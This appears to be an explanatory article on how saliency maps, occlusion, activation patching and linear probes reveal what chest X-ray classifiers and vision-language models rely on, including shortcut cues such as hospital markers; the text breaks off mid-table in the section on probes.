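# Linear Probes and Activation Patching in Medical Image Models: What They Can Establish Beyond Saliency Maps

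## Medical image models, their intermediate layers and saliency maps

A medical image model is a neural network that takes in a scan and outputs a probability for each finding on a list or, in newer systems, a written report. The network has many layers, each of which computes new numbers from the numbers it receives. The numbers a layer computes for one image are its activations. Most of these models are based on a convolutional network or a transformer, and Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* that neither has a decision pathway a person can read directly. One long-standing remedy is the saliency map, a heatmap over the scan that scores how much each region matters to the output. Two other methods work on the activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as the patient's age, from a layer's activations.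 In activation patching, an experimenter replaces chosen activations with those from another image and records how the output changes.

The running example is a classifier that detects pleural effusion, fluid between the lung and the chest wall, in chest X-rays. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) trained a well-known one on 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital, using labels that a rule-based program extracted from the radiologists' reports. Their model reached an AUROC of 0.97 for effusion on 500 test studies, with the majority vote of five radiologists as the reference label.

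AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model scores a random patient who has the finding above a random patient who does not. For example, if three patients with effusion score 0.94, 0.70 and 0.35, and four without it score 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, there are twelve pairs of one patient with effusion and one without. The patient with effusion scores higher in every pair except 0.35 against 0.60, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. A tie counts as half a pair, so a model that gives everyone the same score gets 0.5, the level of chance. Only the order of the scores matters, so a model whose probabilities are all far too high can still have a perfect AUROC.

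### One X-ray through a convolutional network

Irvin and colleagues used DenseNet-121, a convolutional network designed for ordinary photographs and introduced in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016). Its first layer slides 64 small filters over the film. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the results. Each filter's sums form a smaller image called a feature map. If the film is 224 × 224 pixels, the first layer produces 64 feature maps, each 112 × 112. A pooling step then shrinks them to 56 × 56 by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

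Four blocks follow, with 6, 12, 24 and 16 layers. Each layer takes all the feature maps accumulated in its block and adds 32 new ones. Between blocks, the network halves the width and height of the maps, so the grid shrinks from 56 × 56 cells to 28 × 28, then 14 × 14, then 7 × 7. The last block outputs 1,024 feature maps of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels in the film, though its value depends on a much wider area.

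The network then averages each map over its 49 cells. That leaves a vector $h$ of 1,024 numbers, the embedding, which stands for the whole image. The final layer is a weighted sum followed by a squashing function:

$$z = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $z$ is the score for effusion, in log-odds, and $p$ is the probability. The CheXpert model gave one patient with fluid on both sides a probability of 0.936, which corresponds to a score of about 2.7.

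### The same image through a vision transformer

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) replaced the sliding filters with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and treats them much as a language model treats words. RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray model from Microsoft, is one example. According to *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), it has 87 million parameters and cuts a film of 518 × 518 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes 37 × 37 = 1,369 patches. The network multiplies the pixels of each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector of 768 numbers, called a token, and adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also uses one additional token, the CLS token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. This token starts out the same for every image, and the network uses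 it to collect a summary of the image.

All 1,370 tokens now pass through 12 layers. With $z_\ell$ for the tokens after layer $\ell$, each layer does two things:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN only rescales the numbers. MSA (multi-head self-attention) is the step that moves information between tokens, and it has 12 attention heads that run in parallel. Within a head, each token $i$ gets three short vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The head compares the query of token $i$ with the keys of all the tokens, converts the results into weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one, and adds up the values with these weights to give token $i$ the output $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. This lets information computed at the base of the left lung reach the CLS token. The MLP, a small two-layer network,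 then processes every token separately. The plus signs mean that each step adds its result to the token's existing content instead of replacing it.

After the last layer, the CLS token is the embedding, and a linear classifier like the one above turns its 768 numbers into a probability of effusion.

### Reading activations, replacing them, and freezing the network

Anyone with the network's weights can stop the computation at any of these points and copy the activations, or overwrite them and let the later layers run as usual. In a convolutional network, the natural sites for this are a whole feature map, a single cell of the grid, or the pooled vector. In a transformer, they are one token at one layer, the output of an MLP, or the output of one attention head. A 12-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 heads.

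The effect of replacing an activation depends on the architecture. An attention head's output is one term in a long sum, so changing it leaves the other terms in place. In DenseNet-121, later layers of a block receive the earlier feature maps directly, so they still have every earlier map when one layer's 32 maps are overwritten.

The network and the final classifier often come from different people. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) describes a network as $f(e(X;\theta);w)$, where an encoder $e$ with many parameters $\theta$ turns the image $X$ into an embedding, and a final layer $f$ with a few weights $w$ turns the embedding into a diagnosis. Freezing the encoder means holding $\theta$ fixed and training only $w$, which produces a retrained head. A foundation model is an encoder pretrained on a large collection of images so that others can reuse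 it this way. In *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*, Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained RAD-DINO on 838,000 images without labels or text. They then froze it and fitted a linear classifier on 1,500 labelled films. For effusion, it scored 77.8 out of 100 on the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure that, unlike AUROC, depends on how common the finding is. BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on 15 million image–caption pairs, scored 54.1. In another dataset, a linear classifier on the frozen RAD-DINO scored 90.8 for detecting chest tubes.

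The alternative to freezing the encoder is fine-tuning, which also trains the encoder. In *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It*, Seelaboyina (2026) fine-tuned a single chest X-ray foundation model to an average AUROC of 0.828 on a public benchmark, compared with 0.814 for an ensemble of five networks pretrained on everyday photographs. Fine-tuning changes the encoder's activations, so a finding about the frozen encoder may not hold after fine-tuning.

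Probe results also depend on where the activations are read. In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on five frozen transformers with embeddings of 512 to 4,096 numbers. Classifiers that used the whole-image embedding had an AUROC up to 0.243 lower on small lesions than on large ones of the same type. When the team instead averaged only the patch tokens over the lesion, the AUROC was at least 0.899 for every model and lesion type. This second method had a large advantage because a radiologist's box had already marked where to look. Still, each model produced the patch tokens and the whole-image embedding in the same forward pass, and the embedding lacked much of the detail in the patch tokens.

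### Four ways to compute a saliency map

*Gradient maps.* Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a model simple enough to need no explanation. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would be the importance of its pixel. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights are the derivatives of the score $S$ with respect to the pixels. The map is therefore

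$$M_{ij} = \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ij}} \right|_{I_0}$$

and it takes a single backward pass through the network. A bright pixel is one where a very small change would move the score a lot. Later variants, such as the Expected Gradients method, average the gradient along a path from reference images to the film in question and multiply it by the difference between the two.

*Grad-CAM.* Pixel-level gradients tend to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) observes, and *Grad-CAM* (2016) moved the calculation to the last convolutional layer. One takes the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$, averages it over the grid to get one weight per map, adds up the maps with those weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

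$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Enlarging $L$ to the size of the film gives the familiar soft-edged heatmap. The formula is simpler in DenseNet-121. The averaged maps go straight into the final layer, so $\alpha_k$ is that layer's weight for map $k$, up to a constant, and the heatmap shows the classifier's weighted sum at each grid cell before averaging. Irvin and colleagues made their maps this way, and in the patient with fluid on both sides the bright areas fell on the effusions. Their input films were 320 × 320 pixels, which gives a grid of only 10 × 10 cells.

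Attention maps use the weights a transformer already computes between tokens. The simplest kind shows how much weight the CLS token gives to each patch in the last layer. Attention rollout uses all the layers, averaging the heads within each one and then multiplying the resulting matrices together from the first layer to the last. Barekatain and Glocker (2025) note in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* that the product is the same whichever diagnosis one wants to explain. An image's map for effusion would therefore be identical to its map for an enlarged heart. Gradient attention rollout makes the map specific to a diagnosis by multiplying the attention weights by the gradients of that diagnosis's score.

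Occlusion maps need no access to the inside of the model. To make one, a researcher covers a small square of the film with grey, runs the model again, and records how far the probability of effusion falls, then repeats this with the square in different positions across the whole film. Regions where the probability fell most appear bright on the map. The method requires one run of the model per position, and a film with a grey square on it is unlike anything in the training data. Barekatain and Glocker used a related procedure to evaluate other heatmaps. They masked the pixels that a map ranked highest, a few at a time, and measured how quickly the predicted probability dropped.

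How far saliency maps should be trusted is disputed, but demand for them became much more urgent once researchers tried accurate chest X-ray models at hospitals other than those where they had been trained.

### Hospital markers and other shortcuts

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital. The AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays pooled from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from a third institution, in Indiana. Oddly, it was only 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone.

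The pooled figure was so high because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films were labeled as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH films. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the films with that label, and the NIH supplied about 80% of the films without it. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film has an AUROC equal to the average of those two shares, roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

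A network trained to tell the two hospitals apart was right on more than 99.9% of the films from each. Heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. Cropping out the corner would not have done much to hide the hospital, since on average 36 of the 49 grid cells were each enough to identify an NIH film with at least 95% certainty.

A network can learn to recognise the hospital, which does not prove that the pneumonia network did so, but a further experiment by Zech and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on their films and 0.732 on Indiana's. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC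 rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' films and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. Indiana had just 39 pneumonia films, so its figures are rough, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia. A cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease is called a shortcut.

Several teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive films from one collection and negative films from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a detector of this type and found that it lost half its performance at new hospitals. Saliency maps often highlighted the left–right markers. To test whether the markers affected the prediction, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative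 film. The log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 on the negative film, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 on the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect. They also warned that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut, because some shortcuts work there too.

Jabbour and colleagues deliberately created a shortcut by training a heart-failure classifier on data in which the patients with heart failure were mostly the older ones. Its AUROC was 0.66 on test patients without that skew. When they instead froze an encoder trained on pneumonia and retrained only the last layer on the same skewed data, the AUROC on those test patients was 0.84. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, and the comparison does not show what the last layer had stopped relying on.

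### Four questions about one film

The effusion classifier from earlier might be given a film that shows fluid at the base of the left lung and, in the same spot, a chest drain (the tube doctors insert to let the fluid out). If the model correctly predicts effusion, people who ask what it "relied on" may mean any of four things.

1. Where in the image does the evidence lie? The answer is a region, and here the fluid and the drain share one.
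2. What does a given layer contain? A property such as "drain present" is encoded in a layer if a stated kind of probe can recover it from the activations there.
3. What does the output depend on? Information about the drain is used if changing it inside the fixed model changes the reported probability.
4. By what computation does the model get from the pixels to the answer? This means naming the feature maps or attention heads that pick up the drain or the fluid, the route by which that information reaches the final layer, and the way the network combines it with everything else.

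## The view that a tested saliency map is explanation enough

When a model reports an effusion that a radiologist has not noticed, the radiologist will probably ask first where it is. A saliency map shows this. It also lets a doctor see whether the bright areas are the ones they would have looked at themselves, a benefit that Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes. One view is that if the map has passed testing, a hospital needs to know nothing more about the inside of the model.

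There is a good case for this view. Anyone can compare a saliency map with a radiologist's outline, unlike a vector of 1,024 activations. Occlusion is also an experiment, though it intervenes on the input and not on the activations. For example, one can cover the base of the left lung and see the predicted probability of effusion fall. DeGrave and colleagues similarly intervened on the input by swapping the left–right markers between two films, which exposed a shortcut without examining the network's activations.

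Saliency maps may also help radiologists. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. Some of this gain may have come from having already seen the images. A bright spot over a nodule would also help a radiologist find it even if the map were a poor explanation of the model.

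### A map built into the model

Most saliency methods try to explain a network after someone has trained it. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, instead designed a chest X-ray classifier whose output is a sum over regions. It cuts a film of 512 × 512 pixels into 64 squares, runs the same network on each square separately, and averages the 64 scores to get the log-odds for the whole film:

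$$Z = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} z_i$$

The model computes each $z_i$ from one square alone before averaging, so a map of the $z_i$ shows exactly how much each square contributes to the final score. For example, a square at the base of the left lung with a score of 12.8 adds 12.8/64 = 0.2 to the log-odds of effusion.

The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. Across ten findings, the average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for the same type of network applied to the whole film. Across all fourteen findings, it was 0.902 compared with 0.911, and performance fell most for pneumonia.

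The team evaluated the maps on CheXlocalize, a set of films on which radiologists outlined each finding. The brightest point fell inside the outline in 48.5% of cases, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network and 81.4% for a radiologist. For effusion, the better of the team's two map variants scored 46.6%, Grad-CAM 30.8% and the radiologist 71.8%. Grad-CAM++, a later variant of Grad-CAM, did overlap more with the outlines on true positives (0.238 against 0.168, where 1 is a perfect match). Perhaps the best evidence for the design's usefulness is a film that the model wrongly labelled as pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The map traced a chest tube, which is the kind of shortcut a hospital would want to catch.

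### Random weights and radiologists' outlines

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. For example, the gradient map of the model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights produce a new map. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two methods that produce crisp and convincing pictures, among those whose maps hardly depended on the model or its training data.

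*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the random-weights test on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and this time guided backpropagation passed. The outcome therefore depends partly on the images. A method can also pass the test and still mark the wrong region, because the test only checks whether its maps change with the weights.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared maps from seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines. They found that the maps did worse than the radiologists, and that Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small findings and those with complex shapes. Grad-CAM did better when the model was more confident.

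But agreement with an outline is the wrong test of a saliency map if the model relies on the wrong part of the image. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a fracture detector that relies entirely on the left–right marker. One method correctly highlights the marker on every film, while another highlights bones at random. The random method will sometimes hit the fracture and the correct one never will, so a benchmark based on outlines would give the random method a higher score. Judging maps by eye has the same weakness. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians gave 100 heatmaps an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility, and all 100 came from films the model had classified correctly.

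A saliency map needs to be faithful, meaning that changing the regions it marks should change the model's output. Barekatain and Glocker measured faithfulness with their masking test and with the reverse, which reveals the pixels a map ranks highest. On blood-cell images, Grad-CAM did very well with a transformer pretrained by the DINO method. Revealing the top-ranked pixels first gave an average probability of 0.75 for the predicted class, compared with 0.45 when attention rollout ranked the pixels. With another transformer, Swin, rollout was slightly ahead (0.56 against 0.52), so a method's faithfulness needs to be tested on each model.

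### Attention maps against occlusion

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in text. People increasingly present its attention weights as a heatmap of the evidence behind the answer. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) applies three tests to such heatmaps. The models tested are MedGemma-4B (Google's open medical model), two fine-tuned versions of it, the radiology model LLaVA-RAD, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL. The controls are two chest X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM maps, a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50.

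The first test used 637 cases from PadChest, a public X-ray collection, on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings. Sadanandan and Behzadan took the attention from the last text token to the 256 image tokens, kept the top tenth, and measured how well it covered the box. For the original MedGemma, coverage of the true box was 0.037. Coverage was higher for every decoy box, at 0.042 for a shifted box, 0.048 for one of random size and 0.052 for one placed far away.

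On 643 CheXlocalize cases, they measured the share of each map's total brightness that fell inside the radiologist's outline. No map from a vision-language model exceeded 22%. Both classifiers clearly beat shuffled versions of their own maps, but one classifier's share was only 20.9%, slightly below the 21.4% reached by the attention of one fine-tuned MedGemma.

*Occlusion.* The last test compares each heatmap with an experiment. The pair made an occlusion map of each film on a 16 × 16 grid, which takes 256 runs of the model. For the square in row $r$ and column $c$, they recorded

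$$\delta_{r,c} = m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{occluded}}$$

where $m$ is the margin by which the model prefers its original answer. A large positive $\delta$ means that the answer depended on that square. They then ranked the squares by attention and by $\delta$ and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

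| Model | Correlation of attention with occlusion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | −0.121 to −0.075 |
| MedGemma, fine-tuned in layers 15–19 | −0.050 | −0.071 to −0.030 |
| MedGemma, fine-tuned in all layers | −0.168 | −0.190 to −0.146 |
| Qwen3-VL (8 × 8 grid) | −0.117 | −0.130 to −0.104 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | +0.117 to +0.156 |

The MedGemma figures come from 474 PadChest films and the other two from 637. In four of the five models, the squares that received more attention mattered slightly less to the answer. Maps from integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the film, did no better. For the original MedGemma, they had a correlation of −0.276 with the size of the shift, regardless of direction. The minus sign deserves little weight, because on 300 questions from another dataset, VinDr-CXR, the correlations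 for MedGemma's attention were between +0.05 and +0.07. On both datasets, attention is nearly useless as a guide to which squares matter.

LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation, an apparent exception, is misleading because the model barely uses the image, so its heatmap can't be a good explanation of how it does. The model gives the same answer 99.1% of the time when it receives only the question. Covering part of the film therefore changes its output very little, and the correlation compares attention with tiny fluctuations.

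Sadanandan and Behzadan's occlusion table doesn't report how the two classifiers do on the same test. They do show that revealing pixels in the order of DenseNet's map beats revealing them at random, by 0.690 to 0.666, a small but statistically solid difference. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) later ran the 16 × 16 test on chest X-ray classifiers with 984 boxes and reported weak positive correlations of 0.20 and 0.14.

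CheXagent, a vision-language model specialised in chest X-rays, gave different results on two datasets. It does not expose the attention between text and image, so the pair tested its decisions directly by covering either the radiologist's box or a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, covering the box had a much larger effect than covering the random region, with a difference in margin of 0.568. On PadChest the difference was only 0.038, and the 95% interval included zero. The test detected dependence on the annotated region in only one of the datasets, so a hospital could not rely on a test done on images from elsewhere.

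These results are strong evidence against attention maps but much weaker evidence against the view that a *tested* map is enough, because occlusion revealed the attention maps' flaws, and Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend using it to check explanations. The original MedGemma's occlusion map also had 14.8% of its weight inside the radiologist's box, compared with 8.7% for its attention.

### Testing maps with edited X-rays

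A fair test of a saliency map requires X-rays for which we know which region the model used. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such X-rays in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*. They started with X-rays on which experts had drawn a box around a finding, and asked six vision-language models whether there was evidence of it. They kept a case only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an image-editing model removed the finding from the box, and gave the same answer when the same editor altered everything outside the box.

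The filter kept roughly 1.5% to 20% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset. On one dataset, Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the questions correctly, but only 3% passed all the checks. Every question was about a finding that was present, so a model that usually answered yes would score well without using the image. This may account for much of the gap.

Xiong and colleagues then tested 11 existing methods on the 3,940 remaining cases. They scored each method by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the map and the expert's box divided by the total area the two cover. Grad-CAM scored 34%, 9% and 20% on the three datasets. Gradient-weighted attention covered nearly all of every box on all three, but it did this by marking most of the film.

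The paper's own method, MedFocus, is occlusion with patches matched to the anatomy. It finds 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, blacks out a box around each one in turn, and picks the region whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's answer. It also tries some pairs, such as both lungs together. On the three datasets it scored 54%, 15% and 33%. Averaged over datasets and models, it reached 38%, compared with 26% for ordinary occlusion with a tuned threshold. That is a real improvement, but 15% on VinDr-CXR is still poor, and because MedFocus can only pick whole anatomical regions, it cannot mark a small nodule tightly.

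### A saliency map made by activation patching

Saliency maps and interventions on activations are not strict alternatives, because one can build the map out of the interventions. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, do this for vision transformers with a method they call CAAP. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the image $x$ and save the activations.
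2. Run it on a blank white image $x_0$ and save those too.
3. Pick a patch $i$. In the blank run, replace the activations of that patch and its immediate neighbours, a 3 × 3 block $S(i)$, with the ones from the real image, in every layer from the first to about two thirds of the way up.
4. Let the rest of the network run, and record the score for the class of interest.

In symbols, the patched run uses

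$$h_\ell(x)_{S(i)} \text{ inside the block}, \qquad h_\ell(x_0) \text{ elsewhere}$$

for each of those layers $\ell$, and the score that results is the brightness of patch $i$ on the map. Repeating this for every patch gives the full map, and a modified attention mask lets the network compute all the patches in one pass.

The method is meant to fix a weakness of pixel-level tests. The network may not classify a small square of fur on a blank background as a cat, but the token for that square, taken from the middle of the network, already contains the context that identifies the fur as a cat's. The method stops two thirds of the way up the network because tokens in later layers increasingly pick up information from the background too.

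Izadi and colleagues compared CAAP with the simple version that pastes pixels onto a blank image. On a large vision transformer, removing pixels in CAAP's order lowered the average class probability to 42.7%, compared with 55.6% for the pixel version (lower is better). Revealing pixels in that order gave 73.4%, compared with 69.5% (higher is better). CAAP's brightest point also fell on the object in 73% of images, compared with 50% for Grad-CAM. On another transformer, DINOv2, the figure was only 41%, slightly below Grad-CAM's. On DenseNet-161, a larger relative of the network in the effusion example, CAAP's scores for removing and revealing pixels were only marginally better than those of a map made by deleting pixels, but its brightest point fell on the object in 76% of images, compared with 62.5%.

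All of this work used everyday photographs, so the benefit for X-rays is a guess. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Sula, 2026) offers some related evidence. It used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into many separate features, to adjust attention maps. The adjusted maps did 1.8% to 10.8% better on a pixel-flipping test across three datasets, one of them of chest X-rays.

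CAAP's output is still a map of locations, and those locations can be misread. A token in the middle layers contains information from other patches, so a bright spot means that the token at that position carries evidence for the class, but the evidence may have come from another part of the image.

### Grey squares and duplicated evidence

The usual objection to occlusion is that the output may change because the grey square makes the film unusual, rather than because it hides evidence.

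The complaint is reasonable, but the experiments suggest that it weakens the case only moderately. Xiong and colleagues blacked out the region MedFocus had picked, then a region of the same size elsewhere. The average probability of the original answer was 0.22 with the picked region covered and 0.57 with the other covered, so the model was responding to more than the presence of a black box. They also tried replacing regions with realistic healthy tissue, which ought to be the better method, but it did worse at recovering the experts' boxes, 32% against 38%. Sadanandan and Behzadan also varied the fill, and no fill they tried made the correlation between attention and occlusion positive.

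Duplicated evidence is a bigger problem, as Izadi and colleagues point out. Suppose a patient has fluid on both sides. Covering either lung alone may leave the probability high because the fluid on the other side is still visible. The occlusion map is then dark on both sides, although the model's answer depends entirely on the fluid. Covering both lungs together would reveal this, and MedFocus does so, but only for pairs chosen in advance. A 16 × 16 grid has 32,640 pairs of squares, and far more triples.

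### The same place for different reasons

Better fills and cleverer combinations can improve a map. They do not help with a limit that applies even to a perfect one.

In the earlier example, the film shows fluid and a chest drain in the same spot. If model A responds only to fluid and model B only to drains, both predict an effusion on this film. Covering the base of the left lung makes both scores collapse, and covering anything else changes neither. The two models therefore have the same map, and it is completely faithful to each of them. But for a patient whose drain has already removed the fluid, model A correctly predicts no effusion, while model B predicts one that isn't there. The doctor could not have foreseen this error from any test of the original map, because the map correctly showed the region that both models relied on.

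Finer resolution sometimes helps. A drain usually extends beyond the fluid, and MedicalPatchNet's map followed a chest tube along its course. The heart is harder, because a bright area over it might mean that the model has detected the heart's size or a pacemaker lead that crosses it, and the lead lies within the heart's shadow. Size also has no single location. Radiologists judge it by the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest, which depends on both edges of the heart and both sides of the ribcage. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may exclude cases that depend on such cues.

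Some cues are spread across the whole image. Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from most cells of the grid, and Wienholt and colleagues expect that a bias from the scanner's image processing would affect every patch similarly and leave their map roughly uniform.

A defender of maps can correctly reply that looking at more films, including some with a drain and no fluid, or editing the drain out and leaving the fluid, would separate model A from model B. But the explanation then comes from varying a property, "drain present", while holding the rest of the film fixed, and no longer from the region. Somebody has to propose that property, because a map does not supply a list of properties to try. Wienholt and colleagues concede this limit in their own design, saying that it shows where the evidence for a diagnosis arises, while the features inside each patch's network remain a black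 box.

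## The view that linear probes show what a network has learned

A linear probe tests for a named property, which a saliency map cannot do. To test for "drain present" in the effusion classifier, a researcher records a layer's activations for X-rays with and without drains, trains a probe on them to tell the two groups apart, and checks whether it can do so for new patients.

Linear probes have several advantages. A probe gives a number with an error bar, such as an AUROC of 0.92 with a 95% interval of 0.90 to 0.94, so nobody has to judge whether a bright area on a saliency map looks plausible. Probes work for properties that have no single location, such as age or the relative width of the heart. Probing also takes little computation, because the network only has to process each X-ray once. Muthyala and colleagues drew on three collections totalling 492,724 X-rays and used the same procedure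 on five models. Researchers can also fit one probe per layer to see where in the network a property becomes easy to read.

### From photographs to language to X-rays

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed the method for image networks. It compared probes to thermometers, because a probe takes a reading at one point and leaves the network unchanged. Alain and Bengio fitted a probe after each of the 16 blocks in ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. The probes' error fell at almost every step, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. Training had pushed only the final layer to make the classes linearly separable, so the steady improvement in earlier layers was a by-product.

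The improvement seems to conflict with information theory. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so it cannot add information about the image. For any property $Y$ and full layers of activations $h_\ell$ and $h_{\ell+1}$,

$$I(Y; h_{\ell+1}) \le I(Y; h_\ell)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data processing inequality. The pixels therefore contain at least as much information about the class as any later layer does. What increases with depth is how easily a linear classifier can get at it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as computer code. The code contains everything in the picture, but nobody could read it in time to run away. A probe measures this kind of accessibility and not the total information.

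Language researchers began fitting similar classifiers at about the same time, to test whether a model's activations contained information about parts of speech or grammatical structure. *Lost in the Hype* (2026) traces the method from language research through vision to medical models that combine images and text. For example, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) attached 17 probes to a frozen ResNet-50 from MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text, to follow its classifications from layer to layer.

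### How to fit a probe

1. Freeze the network, run it once on every X-ray, and store the activations at the layer of interest. Early layers are too large to use whole. The first ResNet-50 block that Alain and Bengio probed outputs 256 feature maps of 28 × 28 cells, or 200,704 numbers, so they averaged each map over its cells, which leaves 256.
2. Split the data by patient, so that all of one person's X-rays are either in the training set or in the test set. Otherwise the probe might recognise a patient's ribs or pacemaker and recall the label.
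3. Rescale each activation using its mean and spread in the training set, then fit a regularized logistic regression.
4. Measure the AUROC on the test patients, with an interval from repeatedly resampling them.
5. Repeat for every layer and plot the AUROC against depth.

If $h_i$ is the vector of activations for X-ray $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent, the probe gives the probability $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot h_i+b)})$, just as the effusion classifier's final layer does. Fitting it means finding the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

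$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 - C\sum_i \big[\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

The sum is large when the probe is confidently wrong, and the first term penalises large weights. A smaller $C$ gives the penalty more influence. The penalty and the held-out patients are both essential because, with 768 activations and only 500 training X-rays, some set of weights will almost always separate the training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. Muthyala and colleagues tried four values of $C$ from 0.01 to 10, chose between them by cross-validation within the training set, and used the test set once.

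Choosing the best layer can also inflate the result. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, probed several vision-language models for pneumothorax. In Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.634, but this fell to 0.578 when they chose the layer without looking at the patients used for scoring. Because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, they reported the last layer for every model. Qwen2.5-VL's last layer had an AUROC of 0.545.

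### Why the probe is linear

A large neural network trained on an early layer's activations could learn to detect drains by itself, just as it could from the pixels, so its success would give little information about the layer.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect in the language model ELMo. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tag 17. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's tag. They called the difference between the probe's accuracy on the two tasks selectivity.

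| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
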